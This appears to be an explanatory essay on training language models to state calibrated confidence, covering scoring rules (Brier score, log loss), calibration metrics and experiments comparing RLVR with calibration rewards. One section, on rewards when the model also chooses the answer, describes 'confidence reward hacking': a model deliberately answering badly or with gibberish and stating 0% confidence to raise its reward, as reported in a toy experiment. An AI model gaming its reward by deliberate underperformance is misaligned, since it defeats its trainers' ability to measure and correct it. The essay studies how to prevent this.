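# Can human ratings of single answers train a model to be calibrated?

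## Calibration, stated confidence and how answers are rated

Calibration is the agreement between how confident a source is and how often it is right. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The same standard applies to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. A model can express confidence in an answer with a number ("I am 80% sure") or a phrase ("probably", "I think"). Either one is its stated confidence, which research papers often call "verbalized confidence". A calibrated model is right on 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, 50% of those it gives with 50% confidence, and so on. The usual calibration error is overconfidence, where a model's stated confidence is higher than its share of right answers.

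Developers shape how a model answers partly by having people, called raters, judge its answers. A rater usually sees one answer, or two answers to the same question side by side. Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so raters cannot see it.

### What one answer can show

A single answer usually can't show whether a model's stated confidence is calibrated. If a model says it is "90% sure" and is wrong, 90% may still have been the right number, because a calibrated model gets one in ten of its "90%" answers wrong. A model that got none wrong over hundreds of such answers would be underconfident. A right answer doesn't confirm the number either, since even a model that is right on only half of its "90%" answers will often produce one. A wrong answer is slight evidence of overconfidence, because a model that is right on just 60% of its "90%" answers errs four times as often as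 a calibrated one. One answer can refute the stated confidence only at the extremes, as when a model says it is "100% sure" and is wrong.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) note in a footnote to *Beyond Binary Rewards* that once a model has given its answer, the answer is either right or wrong, so its objective probability of being right is 1 or 0. A stated confidence of 90% reflects the predictor's limited information, and it can be checked only against the predictor's other answers. Researchers therefore pool answers of similar confidence and compare the average confidence with the share that were right. *One-Shot Calibration via Model Editing* (2026) describes this standard method in its appendix, noting that each question typically yields only one observed outcome.

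Expected calibration error (ECE) turns that pooling into a single figure. Sort the answers into bins by stated confidence. In each bin, take the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. Then average the gaps, giving each bin a weight in proportion to the number of answers in it. Here is an invented model with 100 answers, 62 of them right:

| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Share right | Gap |
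|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 50% | 0 |
| 70% | 30 | 18 | 60% | 0.10 |
| 90% | 50 | 34 | 68% | 0.22 |

The ECE is 0.20 × 0 + 0.30 × 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.22 = 0.14, so the model's stated confidence is off by 14 percentage points on average. The table shows that the model is well calibrated when it says "50%", but when it says "90%" it is right only 68% of the time.

The figure depends somewhat on where the bins begin and end. If a bin contains equal numbers of answers that are 20 points overconfident and 20 points underconfident, the errors cancel. Partly for this reason, ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026) prefer the Brier score, which needs no bins, in *ConfidenceBench*, a test of stated confidence in 15 models. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated confidence and the outcome, counting 1 for right and 0 for wrong. It is also a proper scoring rule, meaning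 that stating the true probability gets the best expected score. The questions had four options each, and five of the 15 models scored worse than they would have by guessing at random and stating 25% confidence every time.

### A calibrated model can still be useless

That guesser is calibrated, but its advice isn't useful. If we replace every stated confidence in the 100 invented answers with 62%, all the answers fall into one bin, where the average confidence and the share right are both 62%, so the ECE is zero. The new model beats the one in the table on ECE, but its stated confidence doesn't help the reader tell right answers from wrong ones, because it is the same for all of them. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) makes the same point with a constant 60%, and *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language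 Models* (Srey, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) warns of the same degenerate case.

The constant model lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as the share of bets you would win if you repeatedly drew one right answer and one wrong answer at random and bet that the right one had the higher confidence. Ties count half, so a model that always gives 62% confidence scores 0.5, the same as a coin flip. A perfect score is 1. The model in the table scores 0.58, only slightly better than chance, but its badly calibrated numbers do carry a little information that the constant model's perfectly calibrated ones lack.

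A model can also be badly calibrated but still separate its right answers from its wrong ones perfectly. If a model states 95% confidence in every right answer and 90% in every wrong one, and gets 62 of 100 right, its ECE is 0.37 but its AUROC is 1. A reader who knew this pattern could sort its answers without a mistake.

*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) reports a milder case. ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra was asked to pick open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least an even chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. (These are probabilities of solving a problem, not of an answer being right, but calibration is calculated the same way.) After an audit, 87 conjectures counted. The average stated probability was 0.617, but the model solved only nine, or about 10%, for an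 ECE of 0.513. The AUROC was nevertheless 0.714. The model solved four of the 17 conjectures it had put at 75% or more, against five of the other 70. The AUROC is a rough estimate, because there were only nine successes and some of their proofs were linked. Still, a mathematician deciding which problem to spend a month on would do well to follow the model's ranking and ignore the probabilities themselves.

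Miscalibration is also easier to repair than poor discrimination. A developer can use a record of past answers to relabel every "90%" as "68%". Rescaling that keeps the order of the answers doesn't change AUROC, and no rescaling can separate the constant model's right answers from its wrong ones. Poor discrimination matters even when a model is well calibrated. Yona and colleagues simulated such a model with an error rate of 25% and an AUROC of 0.71, near the bottom of the 0.70 to 0.85 range they find typical in the literature on factual questions. To cut its errors to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers, the model would also have to withhold 52% of its right answers.

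### From ratings to training

How raters judge an answer affects what a model can learn from their ratings. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) asked one group of crowdworkers to score the overall quality of model outputs from 1 to 5, using whatever criteria they thought important. A different group marked whether each output contained any of ten kinds of error. Factual errors lowered the quality score far less than refusals to answer did. A quality rating is therefore a poor substitute for a verdict (a judgement that an answer is right or wrong).

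The most common form of feedback is preference data, which are records of which of two answers to the same prompt a rater liked better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) explains that even when raters give scores from 1 to 5, developers mostly keep only which answer the rater preferred and drop by how much.

A reward model is a second model that developers train on preference data to give any single answer a score. The standard recipe assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends only on the difference between their scores r(A) and r(B):

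P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred, a lead of one point gives the higher-scored answer a 73% chance, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) observes that this amounts to logistic regression on score differences. Adding ten points to both scores changes none of these probabilities, so a score of 3 has no meaning by itself and doesn't give the probability that the answer is right. The fitting procedure only requires each pair to come out in the rater's order, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that a rater may reward confidence even when the answer is wrong.

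Lambert outlines reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in three steps: training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting preference data and fitting a reward model to them, and having the first model generate answers and adjusting it towards those that score well. The reward model gives the whole response a single score, which covers the claim, the tone and any stated confidence, such as "90% sure". If raters like the phrase "90% sure", training will produce more of it regardless of how often the model is right when it says this. AI systems now do some of the rating, but according to Lambert the leading laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

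Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the newer method, replaces the reward model with an automatic checker, which compares each answer with a known solution and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Stated confidence doesn't affect the reward, so a lucky guess scores as high as a well-founded answer. Admitting ignorance scores 0, the same as a mistake, so the model does at least as well by guessing.

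Damani and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, in this way on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, and then prompted it for its confidence. It was right 63.0% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, the same figures it would get by saying "100%" every time. The model was already overconfident before RLVR, when it was right only 39.7% of the time and its ECE was 0.53. ECE can fall simply because accuracy rises, and on six other sets of questions, where accuracy barely moved, ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found a similar drift in another open model, Qwen3-8B, whose average confidence rose during training from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

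### Four judgements of a single answer

Say a model answers a history question with "Spain and Portugal signed the Treaty of Tordesillas in 1494; I am 90% sure." Someone who sees only this answer could supply four different signals:

1. a preference or quality rating: how good the answer is, or whether it beats another one;
2. a verdict on correctness: whether 1494 is the right year;
3. an opinion on whether the confidence fits: whether 90% was too much, too little or about right;
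4. a decision to rely on the answer: whether to copy the date into an essay or look it up first.

A verdict on whether an answer is correct depends on a fact about the world, while a preference may depend only on how the answer reads. An opinion on the stated confidence is arguably the oddest of the four kinds of rating, although it looks like the most direct route to calibration. A rater who knows that a date is right has no obvious reason to favour 90% over 100%, and one who knows that it is wrong will find both 90% and 60% too high. Neither has seen the model's other "90%" answers, and calibration depends on how many of those are right. A decision based on the answer depends on the stated confidence and on how bad a mistake would be for the person deciding.

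An ordinary reader is in much the same position as the rater, usually with less time. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed people a question with a model's answer and explanation, and asked how likely the answer was to be right. They used GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now old models. The readers' estimates separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, only slightly better than chance. The probabilities that the models internally assigned to their answers scored 0.75 to 0.78. On the multiple-choice questions, where the models were right about half the time, people's own final choice matched the model's in 82% of cases. The models' internal probabilities therefore held useful information about likely errors that the explanations did not convey to readers.

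Stated confidence could show readers how likely an answer is to be correct. A reader who knows that nine in ten answers marked "90%" are correct can accept one on a trivia question but check one before filing a tax return. If a model gives "62%" for every answer, its stated confidence doesn't help the reader decide which answers to check. But whether "90%" is accurate depends on many answers that the reader will never see, so calibration has to come from training.

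Whether any of the four signals can teach calibration when given one answer at a time depends on what each score rewards. No single score detects calibration, but a training run adds up a great many scores, and the total can favour a calibrated model.

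## How a score for one answer can reward calibration over many

Meteorologists had to grade stated probabilities long before chatbots existed. Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wrote in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950) that checking weather forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century, partly because people could not agree on a scale of goodness. The score now named after him grades forecasts one at a time but still rewards calibration, and a few lines of algebra show why.

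### Why the Brier score is lowest at the true probability

Suppose a model states confidence q in answers that are right with probability p. Here p is the share of right answers among those that the model can't tell apart. If an answer is right, the Brier loss is (1 − q)², which happens with probability p. If it is wrong, the loss is q², which happens with probability 1 − p. The expected loss is therefore

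L(q) = p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²

Multiplying out gives q² − 2pq + p, which is the same as

L(q) = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't contain q, so the stated confidence can't affect it. The first term is zero when q = p and positive otherwise. Expected loss is therefore lowest when the model states the true probability.

If p = 0.7, stating 70% gives an expected loss of 0.21, stating 90% gives 0.25, and stating 100% gives 0.30. Understating the probability also raises the expected loss, to 0.25 for a stated 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) works through the same case and explains that a forecaster who says 90% loses little when right but a great deal in the 30% of cases that go wrong, while one who says 50% fails to use what they know.

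If an answer is right, the best confidence to have stated was 100%, and if it is wrong, 0%. Each verdict therefore pushes the stated confidence, q, towards one end of the scale, but the strength of the push depends on q. A small increase in q lowers the loss on a right answer at the rate 2(1 − q) and raises it on a wrong one at the rate 2q. At q = 0.9, each right answer pushes confidence up with a force of 0.2 and each wrong one pushes it down with a force of 1.8. If 70 of 100 answers are right, the total is 14 up and 54 down, so confidence falls. At q = 0.7, the same answers give a total of 42 in each direction, so confidence does not change.

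The rater only has to judge whether each answer is right, not whether "90%" was the right confidence. A rater could therefore work through the answers one by one without seeing the model's confidence. The formula turns each judgment and the stated confidence into a score. The training algorithm then takes a batch of scored answers, changes the model slightly to raise the average score, and moves on to the next batch. Damani and colleagues sampled 32 responses to each question and used batches of 2,048.

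The averaging can even reproduce the effect of the Brier score with a reward that looks different. *SanSi* (2026) describes a model that picks from a list of options, where the probability of picking an option is also the model's stated confidence in it. The reward is 1 or 0 for correctness, minus that probability. Averaged over the sampled answers, the update to the model is proportional to the one the Brier score would give. This depends on the stated confidence being the same number as the probability of picking the option. If a chatbot wrote its confidence as separate text, the same reward would be highest at "0%", because any confidence it stated would be subtracted from its reward.

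### The same verdicts can teach overconfidence

Squaring the error matters because absolute error would not reward calibration. Under absolute error, an answer given with 70% confidence loses 0.3 if it is right and 0.7 if it is wrong. If p is the probability that an answer is right and q is the stated confidence, the expected loss is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. For p = 0.7 this equals 0.7 − 0.4q, which is 0.42 at 70% confidence but only 0.30 at 100%. Each right answer pushes confidence up and each wrong answer pushes it down with the same force, whatever the value of q. Training on the same verdicts would therefore push confidence to 100% if more than half the answers are right and to 0% if fewer are.

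Here is the expected loss under four formulas when 70% of the answers are right:

| Stated confidence | Brier score | Log loss | Absolute error | Wrong side of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.30 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.30 |

Log loss is −ln(q) for a right answer and −ln(1 − q) for a wrong one. Like the Brier score, it is lowest on average when q is the true probability, but it has no upper limit, so one wrong answer at 100% confidence makes the loss infinite. The score in the last column is 1 when the stated confidence is on the wrong side of 50% and 0.5 when it is exactly 50%.

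Under a proper scoring rule, other stated confidences may score as well on average as the true probability. *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (Dimitriadis, Gneiting and Jordan, 2020) calls a rule strictly proper if none does. The Brier score and log loss are strictly proper, while absolute error isn't proper. The rule in the last column is proper but not strictly proper, because 70%, 90% and 100% tie. *The Hitchhiker's Guide* says that accuracy isn't a proper rule, but the distinction between proper and strictly proper is more useful here. Under the RLVR reward, every stated confidence ties, so the reward doesn't correct a model that drifts towards certainty for other reasons.

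Absolute error does no harm when the target is already an average. If confidence is compared with a share of 0.7 instead of individual verdicts of 0 or 1, the error is lowest at 70% confidence. Ma and colleagues use absolute error in roughly this way, by rewarding confidence close to a smoothed accuracy.

There are infinitely many proper rules. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) cites a 1971 result by the statistician Leonard Savage that matches them with convex functions, which are curves that never bend downwards. For example, if we count the Brier score's loss as a negative reward, an honest forecaster's expected reward is −p(1 − p), where p is the true probability. This is a U-shaped curve that is 0 at both ends and −0.25 in the middle. The expected reward for always saying "90%" is a straight line in p that touches the curve at p = 0.9 and lies below it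 everywhere else, so saying "90%" is best only when the true probability is 90%. Any convex curve has a set of such lines, which define a proper rule.

A rule doesn't need a full percentage scale to reward honesty. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a comparison of marking schemes for multiple-choice tests, includes a scheme with three confidence levels:

- low: 1 mark if right, 0 if wrong;
- middle: 2 marks if right, −2 if wrong;
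- high: 3 marks if right, −6 if wrong.

If a candidate has probability p of being right, the expected marks are p for "low", 4p − 2 for "middle" and 9p − 6 for "high". "Low" is therefore best when p is below two thirds, "middle" is best between two thirds and 80%, and "high" is best above that. A candidate with a 70% chance of being right expects 0.7 marks from "low", 0.8 from "middle" and 0.3 from "high", and so should choose "middle".

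### What else the Brier score rewards

If a score rewarded only calibration, a model could get full marks with a constant confidence. The Brier score also rewards discrimination. The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that the average Brier score splits into three parts, which Arnold, Walz and colleagues (2023), in *Decompositions of the mean continuous ranked probability score*, write as

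Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + uncertainty

Calculating them starts with replacing each stated confidence with the share of answers that were right at that confidence. Miscalibration is how much this correction lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty is r(1 − r), the Brier score of a forecaster who always states the overall share of right answers, r. Discrimination is how much lower the Brier score of the corrected confidences is than that forecaster's.

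The first row below is the invented model from the ECE table above, and the third is the same model with each confidence relabelled as the share right. All four models get 62 of 100 answers right:

| Model | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says 50%, 70% or 90% | 0.027 | 0.005 | 0.236 | 0.258 |
| Always says 62% | 0 | 0 | 0.236 | 0.236 |
| Says 50%, 60% or 68% | 0 | 0.005 | 0.236 | 0.231 |
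| Says 95% if right, 90% if wrong | 0.309 | 0.236 | 0.236 | 0.309 |

The constant model scores better than the original, whose overconfidence hurts its score more than its slight discrimination helps. The relabelled version of the original scores better still, so training shouldn't end at the constant model. The model in the last row separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly but has the worst score of the four. If its 95% were changed to 100% and its 90% to 0%, it would have the best possible score.

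Brier training rewards discrimination when p differs between subjects. Say a model is right on 90% of history questions and 50% of chemistry questions, and gets equal numbers of each. If it says "70%" every time, it is calibrated overall and its expected loss is 0.21. If it says "90%" on history and "50%" on chemistry, its expected loss falls to 0.17. The model therefore lowers its expected loss by using whatever it can tell about its own chances of being right.

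Murphy's discrimination term doesn't depend on whether the higher probabilities go to events that happen or to events that don't. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) gives the extreme case of a forecaster that assigns 0% to everything that happens and 100% to everything that doesn't. It gets the maximum discrimination score, though its AUROC would be 0, and its entire penalty is counted as miscalibration.

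*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to every proper score, so log loss also rewards both qualities. Measuring with Murphy's version, though, requires many answers at each level of confidence. If a model gave every answer a different figure, such as 71.3% or 71.4%, each group would contain one answer, so its share of correct answers would be 0 or 1, and the formula would count the whole Brier score as miscalibration. The score and the incentive it gives don't depend on grouping.

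### When the model also chooses the answer

A weather forecaster can't affect whether it rains, but a language model controls its answer as well as its confidence, so it can change the uncertainty term, r(1 − r), by changing how often it is right. That term is zero if the model is always right or always wrong.

This lets a model lower its loss by deliberately answering badly. If a model has a 40% chance of answering a hard question correctly, its expected Brier loss is 0.24 when it tries its best and states a confidence of 40%. If it instead writes gibberish and states a confidence of 0%, its loss is zero and it is perfectly calibrated.

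Damani and colleagues close the loophole by adding a reward for being right:

reward = correctness − (q − correctness)²

Correctness is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a right answer earns 1 − (1 − q)² and a wrong one earns −q². The bonus for correctness doesn't depend on q, so the best confidence is still q = p. With that confidence, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p), or p². An honest attempt at the hard question now earns 0.16 on average, and gibberish earns nothing. Their theorem states that, for any given answer, the expected reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the probability of being right, and that among answers with honest confidence, it is highest for the one most likely to be right.

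One might expect any proper rule to work equally well in place of the Brier score. It doesn't. Write S(p, 1) for the penalty on a right answer given with confidence p, S(p, 0) for the penalty on a wrong one, and λ for the bonus for being right. The best expected reward at accuracy p is then

W(p) = λp − pS(p, 1) − (1 − p)S(p, 0)

With a proper rule, a tiny change in the stated confidence has no first-order effect on the expected score at the optimum, so the slope of W is λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). Greater accuracy always raises W if the bonus λ is at least S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) for every p. This difference is the extra penalty for being right rather than wrong after stating a low confidence. For the Brier score it is 1 − 2p, which is never more than 1, so a bonus of 1 is enough.

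For log loss, the extra penalty for a right answer is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus can always offset it. With a bonus of 1, a model that states 1% confidence gets about −3.6 if it is right and about −0.01 if it is wrong, so it does better by answering wrong on purpose. Even when the model has a 50% chance of being right, an honest attempt has an expected reward of −0.19, while deliberately failing and reporting 0% confidence gets zero. Damani and colleagues found this behavior in a toy prediction task, where a model trained with log loss almost always gave an invalid answer and 0% confidence.

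Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, generalise the result by letting the bonus depend on confidence. They describe a reward scheme as a pair of functions, where f(c) is the reward for a right answer given with confidence c and g(c) is the reward for a wrong one. The scheme should make honest confidence optimal, and an honest model's expected reward should never fall as its accuracy rises. The second requirement matters because a model can always lower its accuracy by mixing gibberish in with its real attempts. If lower accuracy gave a higher expected reward anywhere on the scale, the model could raise its reward this way, which they call "confidence reward hacking".

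For smooth functions f and g, the theorem says that a scheme is safe over the whole range of confidence exactly when it meets these conditions:

1. f′(c)/(c − 1) and g′(c)/c are equal at every c;
2. their common value is never positive;
3. as c approaches zero, f(c) is at least as large as g(c).

Condition 1 is the balance of forces described earlier. It can be rearranged as c·f′(c) = −(1 − c)·g′(c), which means that if the stated confidence is true, the expected gain from raising it slightly when the answer is right equals the expected loss when the answer is wrong. Condition 2 means that more confidence never lowers the reward for a right answer or raises it for a wrong one. Condition 3 requires that a right answer gets at least as much reward as a wrong one at the lowest confidence, and conditions 1 and 2 then ensure the same at every other confidence. When the common value is strictly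 negative, the true probability is the only confidence that maximizes the expected reward.

The conditions sort the candidates as follows:

| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Is honest confidence best? | When does an honest attempt beat deliberate failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Ties with all others | Always |
| c | −c | No | Condition 1 already fails |
| −(1 − c)² | −c² | Yes | Never |
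| 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | Yes | Always |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | Yes | Above a 50% chance of being right |
| 1 + ln(c) | ln(1 − c) | Yes | Above a 64.8% chance |
| c | c + ln(1 − c) | Yes | Always |

The fourth row is the reward of Damani and colleagues. It only just meets condition 3, since right and wrong answers both earn 0 at the lowest confidence. Doubling the weight on the Brier term, as in the fifth row, violates the condition. Log loss can be made safe if the developer sets a minimum confidence. Tan and colleagues divide the logarithms by ln 202, or about 5.3, and show that the scheme is then safe for any confidence above 1/203, or roughly 0.5%. They also prove that, apart from fixed offsets, every safe scheme amounts to an average over quizzes with different penalties for a wrong answer.

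Safe schemes still differ in how much they penalize overstating and understating a probability. With the Brier score, overstating a true 70% by 20 points lowers the expected reward as much as understating it by 20 points. With the pair in the last row, overstating it by 20 points lowers the expected reward by 0.13, while understating it by the same amount lowers it by 0.05. This difference matters only when a model can't quite find the true probability, because it will then tend to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. A developer worried about overconfidence therefore has a reason to prefer the last row.

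### What the guarantee takes for granted

All of this assumes that the verdicts are right on average. If a checker passes a fifth of the wrong answers, a model with a true accuracy of 70% gets the best score by reporting 76% confidence. Damani and colleagues kept only mathematics problems with numerical answers for training, partly so that the automatic checker would make almost no mistakes.

The confidence must also be in a form that the scoring formula can use. Damani and colleagues required a number between 0 and 1 inside special markers, and gave part of the reward for following that format. Whole percentages also work, because Tan and colleagues show that, under mild extra assumptions, the best choice is one of the two permitted values on either side of the true probability. A word like "probably" can be scored only if a developer assigns it a number or a pair of rewards, as the three-level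 marking scheme does with "low", "middle" and "high". The theorems also assume one answer that is either right or wrong. An essay with 30 claims would need 30 verdicts and 30 stated confidences, or a rule for partial credit.

A fixed formula must then set the reward. Fitting a reward model to preference data does not ensure that its scores satisfy condition 1, and neither does using a rater's opinion of whether "90%" sounded about right. Either method might happen to favour honest confidence, but there is no mathematical reason to expect it.

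Training also has to maximise the plain average of the score. *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse Agents* considers an investor who pays an analyst for a probability that a project will succeed. It warns that a rule that is proper for someone who cares only about average pay may not be proper for someone who dislikes risk. Suppose the pay is 1 minus the Brier loss, and the analyst values money by its square root. If the true chance of success is 70%, the analyst does best by reporting about 65%. The investor can make the honest report the best one again by paying the square of the original amount, which cancels the square root.

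Training algorithms can also depart from the plain average. Standard group relative policy optimization (GRPO) compares each response's reward with the average for the same question, then divides by the spread of those rewards. This division gives some questions more weight than others for reasons unrelated to the scoring rule. Damani and colleagues used a variant of GRPO without the division, as did Tan and colleagues.

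The last assumption is that the model can represent the right probabilities. The derivation shows which confidence would be best, but not that a model with limited capacity will reach it. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) shows that minimising a proper loss can leave a simple model badly calibrated. Its example uses logistic regression, which fits an S-shaped curve of probability to the data. Half the cases are "no", with a measurement x spread evenly from −3 to 1, and half are "yes", with x spread evenly from −1 to 3. The true probability of "yes" is therefore 0% below −1, 50% between −1 and 1, and 100% above 1, which no S-shaped curve can match exactly. The curve with the lowest log loss gives probabilities above and below 50% for cases where the true probability is exactly 50%. The model could be perfectly calibrated by giving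 50% for every case, but that has a higher log loss, so training favours the miscalibrated curve.

Błasiok and colleagues also work out when this can't happen. Under a strictly proper loss, a model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no relabelling of its stated confidences would lower its expected loss. The invented model from earlier is not calibrated, because relabelling its "90%" as "68%" cuts the average Brier loss on those answers from 0.27 to 0.22, an easy gain that training has missed. A model with no such gain left at any level of confidence is calibrated, but it may still be far from the best possible predictor.

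They also prove an approximate version. The gap is the most that a relabelling without sudden jumps could reduce the average Brier loss. They measure miscalibration with smooth calibration error, which is related to ECE but needs no bins. The square of this error is at most the gap, and the gap is at most twice the error. For the invented model, the gap is 0.027 and the smooth calibration error is 0.14, the same as its ECE. The square of 0.14 is about 0.020, which is below the gap. If a developer reduces the gap to 0.0001, the smooth calibration error is at most 0.01.

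This gives some reason for optimism about large neural networks. A few extra layers can carry out a gradual relabelling, which logistic regression can't do, so a network trained until no easy gains remain should be close to calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues offer this as a heuristic explanation, not a theorem about real networks. It also applies less well to a chatbot's stated confidence than to a network that outputs a probability directly, because reinforcement learning can only compare numbers that the model actually writes. If a model says "100%" in every sampled response, the scores can't show that "70%" would have done better. Damani and colleagues suspect that models just trained with RLVR, which may have little variety left in their outputs, make poor starting points for calibration training.

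Even a model that leaves no gain on its training questions may leave one on new questions. Błasiok and colleagues suggest that this is why an earlier generation of image classifiers was poorly calibrated, because developers trained them on small datasets until they fitted every example. A language model that has memorised the answers to its training questions is right about nearly all of them, so a proper score correctly rewards it for saying "100%". It may then keep saying "100%" about questions it has never seen.

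## What training on stated confidence has achieved

An early way to teach a model calibrated confidence was to train it on target confidence levels, as Lin, Hilton and Evans did with GPT-3 in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022). Damani and colleagues describe the method as fine-tuning the model to predict its confidence in a given answer, with measured accuracy as the target. Measuring accuracy means averaging over many answers, which has to be done before training. Most later experiments score each answer separately with a proper scoring rule, so the averaging happens during training.

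### Adding the Brier score to the reward

Damani and colleagues call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). The model reasons about a question, answers it, briefly analyzes its uncertainty in writing, and then states a confidence between 0 and 1. Its reward is correctness minus the Brier loss, as above.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions. Each question normally comes with ten paragraphs, two of which contain the facts needed to answer it. To create uncertainty, they removed both of those paragraphs from a third of the questions and one of them from another third.

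Software judged every answer by checking whether it exactly matched a reference answer. Most of the experiments below also used an automatic checker, so they test the scoring principle, not human raters. A human rater who gave the same verdicts would produce the same rewards, but would struggle with the volume. At 32 responses per question, one pass through 20,000 questions takes 640,000 verdicts, although a rater would need to judge each distinct answer to a question only once.

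The main comparison is with RLVR. Damani and colleagues also tried two other ways of getting a confidence out of the RLVR model. One was a classifier, a second model of the same size that they trained to predict whether the first model's answer was right. The other was the average probability that the RLVR model gave to the words of its answer. The last two columns are averages over six sets of questions that the models had not trained on, covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense:

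| Method | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE, unfamiliar sets | AUROC, unfamiliar sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| RLVR | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLVR with classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLVR, answer probability | 63.0% | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.60 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 | 0.68 |

RLCR cut ECE on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03 and lowered accuracy by about one point. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, mostly because average confidence came down to match accuracy. A model with RLCR's accuracy could have scored 0.235 by stating 62% confidence for every answer. The remaining improvement of about 0.025 came from giving lower confidence to answers that were more likely to be wrong.

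On the unfamiliar questions, the ECE of 0.21 is less than half that of RLVR, but stated confidence was still off by 21 points on average. AUROC hardly changed, at 0.68, so the model could still rank its answers on new subjects about as well as before. However, its overall level of confidence no longer matched its accuracy. The classifier became worse at ranking answers, as its AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.58.

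In a second experiment, on 15,000 mathematics problems, RLCR reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10 with almost the same accuracy (72.7% against 72.9%). The classifier had the same ECE and a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67). Damani and colleagues also tried fine-tuning the model on 500 examples of uncertainty analysis written by DeepSeek-R1 before RLCR. ECE then fell to 0.08 and AUROC rose to 0.78, matching the classifier's, but accuracy on unfamiliar questions fell from 50.9% to 43.8%.

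The written analysis contributes less to calibration than the reward does. When Damani and colleagues prompted the HotpotQA-trained RLVR model to analyse its uncertainty, its ECE fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the RLCR model to skip the analysis, its ECE was 0.09, and its responses were less than half as long.

They also ran a check that doesn't require knowing which answers are correct. If a question has only one right answer and a model gives different answers on different attempts, its confidences in those answers should add up to no more than 100%. The RLCR model's totals were close to 100% on HotpotQA. They were often higher on unfamiliar questions, though less so than the RLVR model's.

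### Repeats by other teams

Three teams have since trained models on mathematics with the same reward, as a baseline for methods of their own: Lee and Lee (2026), in *RL-ARC*, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, and Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. Here are their results on mathematics next to the original ones. Each team used its own test problems, so only the comparison within a row is meaningful:

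| Experiment | Model | Accuracy, RLVR | Accuracy, RLCR | ECE, RLVR | ECE, RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damani and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B | 72.9% | 72.7% | 0.26 | 0.10 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen2.5-7B | 56.9% | 54.8% | 0.40 | 0.22 |
| Lee and Lee | Qwen3-8B | 66.6% | 66.0% | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Lee and Lee | Llama-8B | 59.5% | 52.1% | 0.35 | 0.29 |
| Fan and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 70.6% | 68.2% | 0.20 | 0.16 |
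| Wang and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 64.2% | 65.3% | 0.32 | 0.14 |

Calibration improved in every case, though the calibration error never again fell to 0.10. Accuracy fell in five of the six cases, and by more than seven points for the Llama model. The theory guarantees only that a model gains nothing by answering badly on purpose, not that a model learning both mathematics and calibration will learn mathematics as fast as one learning mathematics alone. On unfamiliar questions, however, two of Lee and Lee's three RLCR models were more accurate than their RLVR counterparts.

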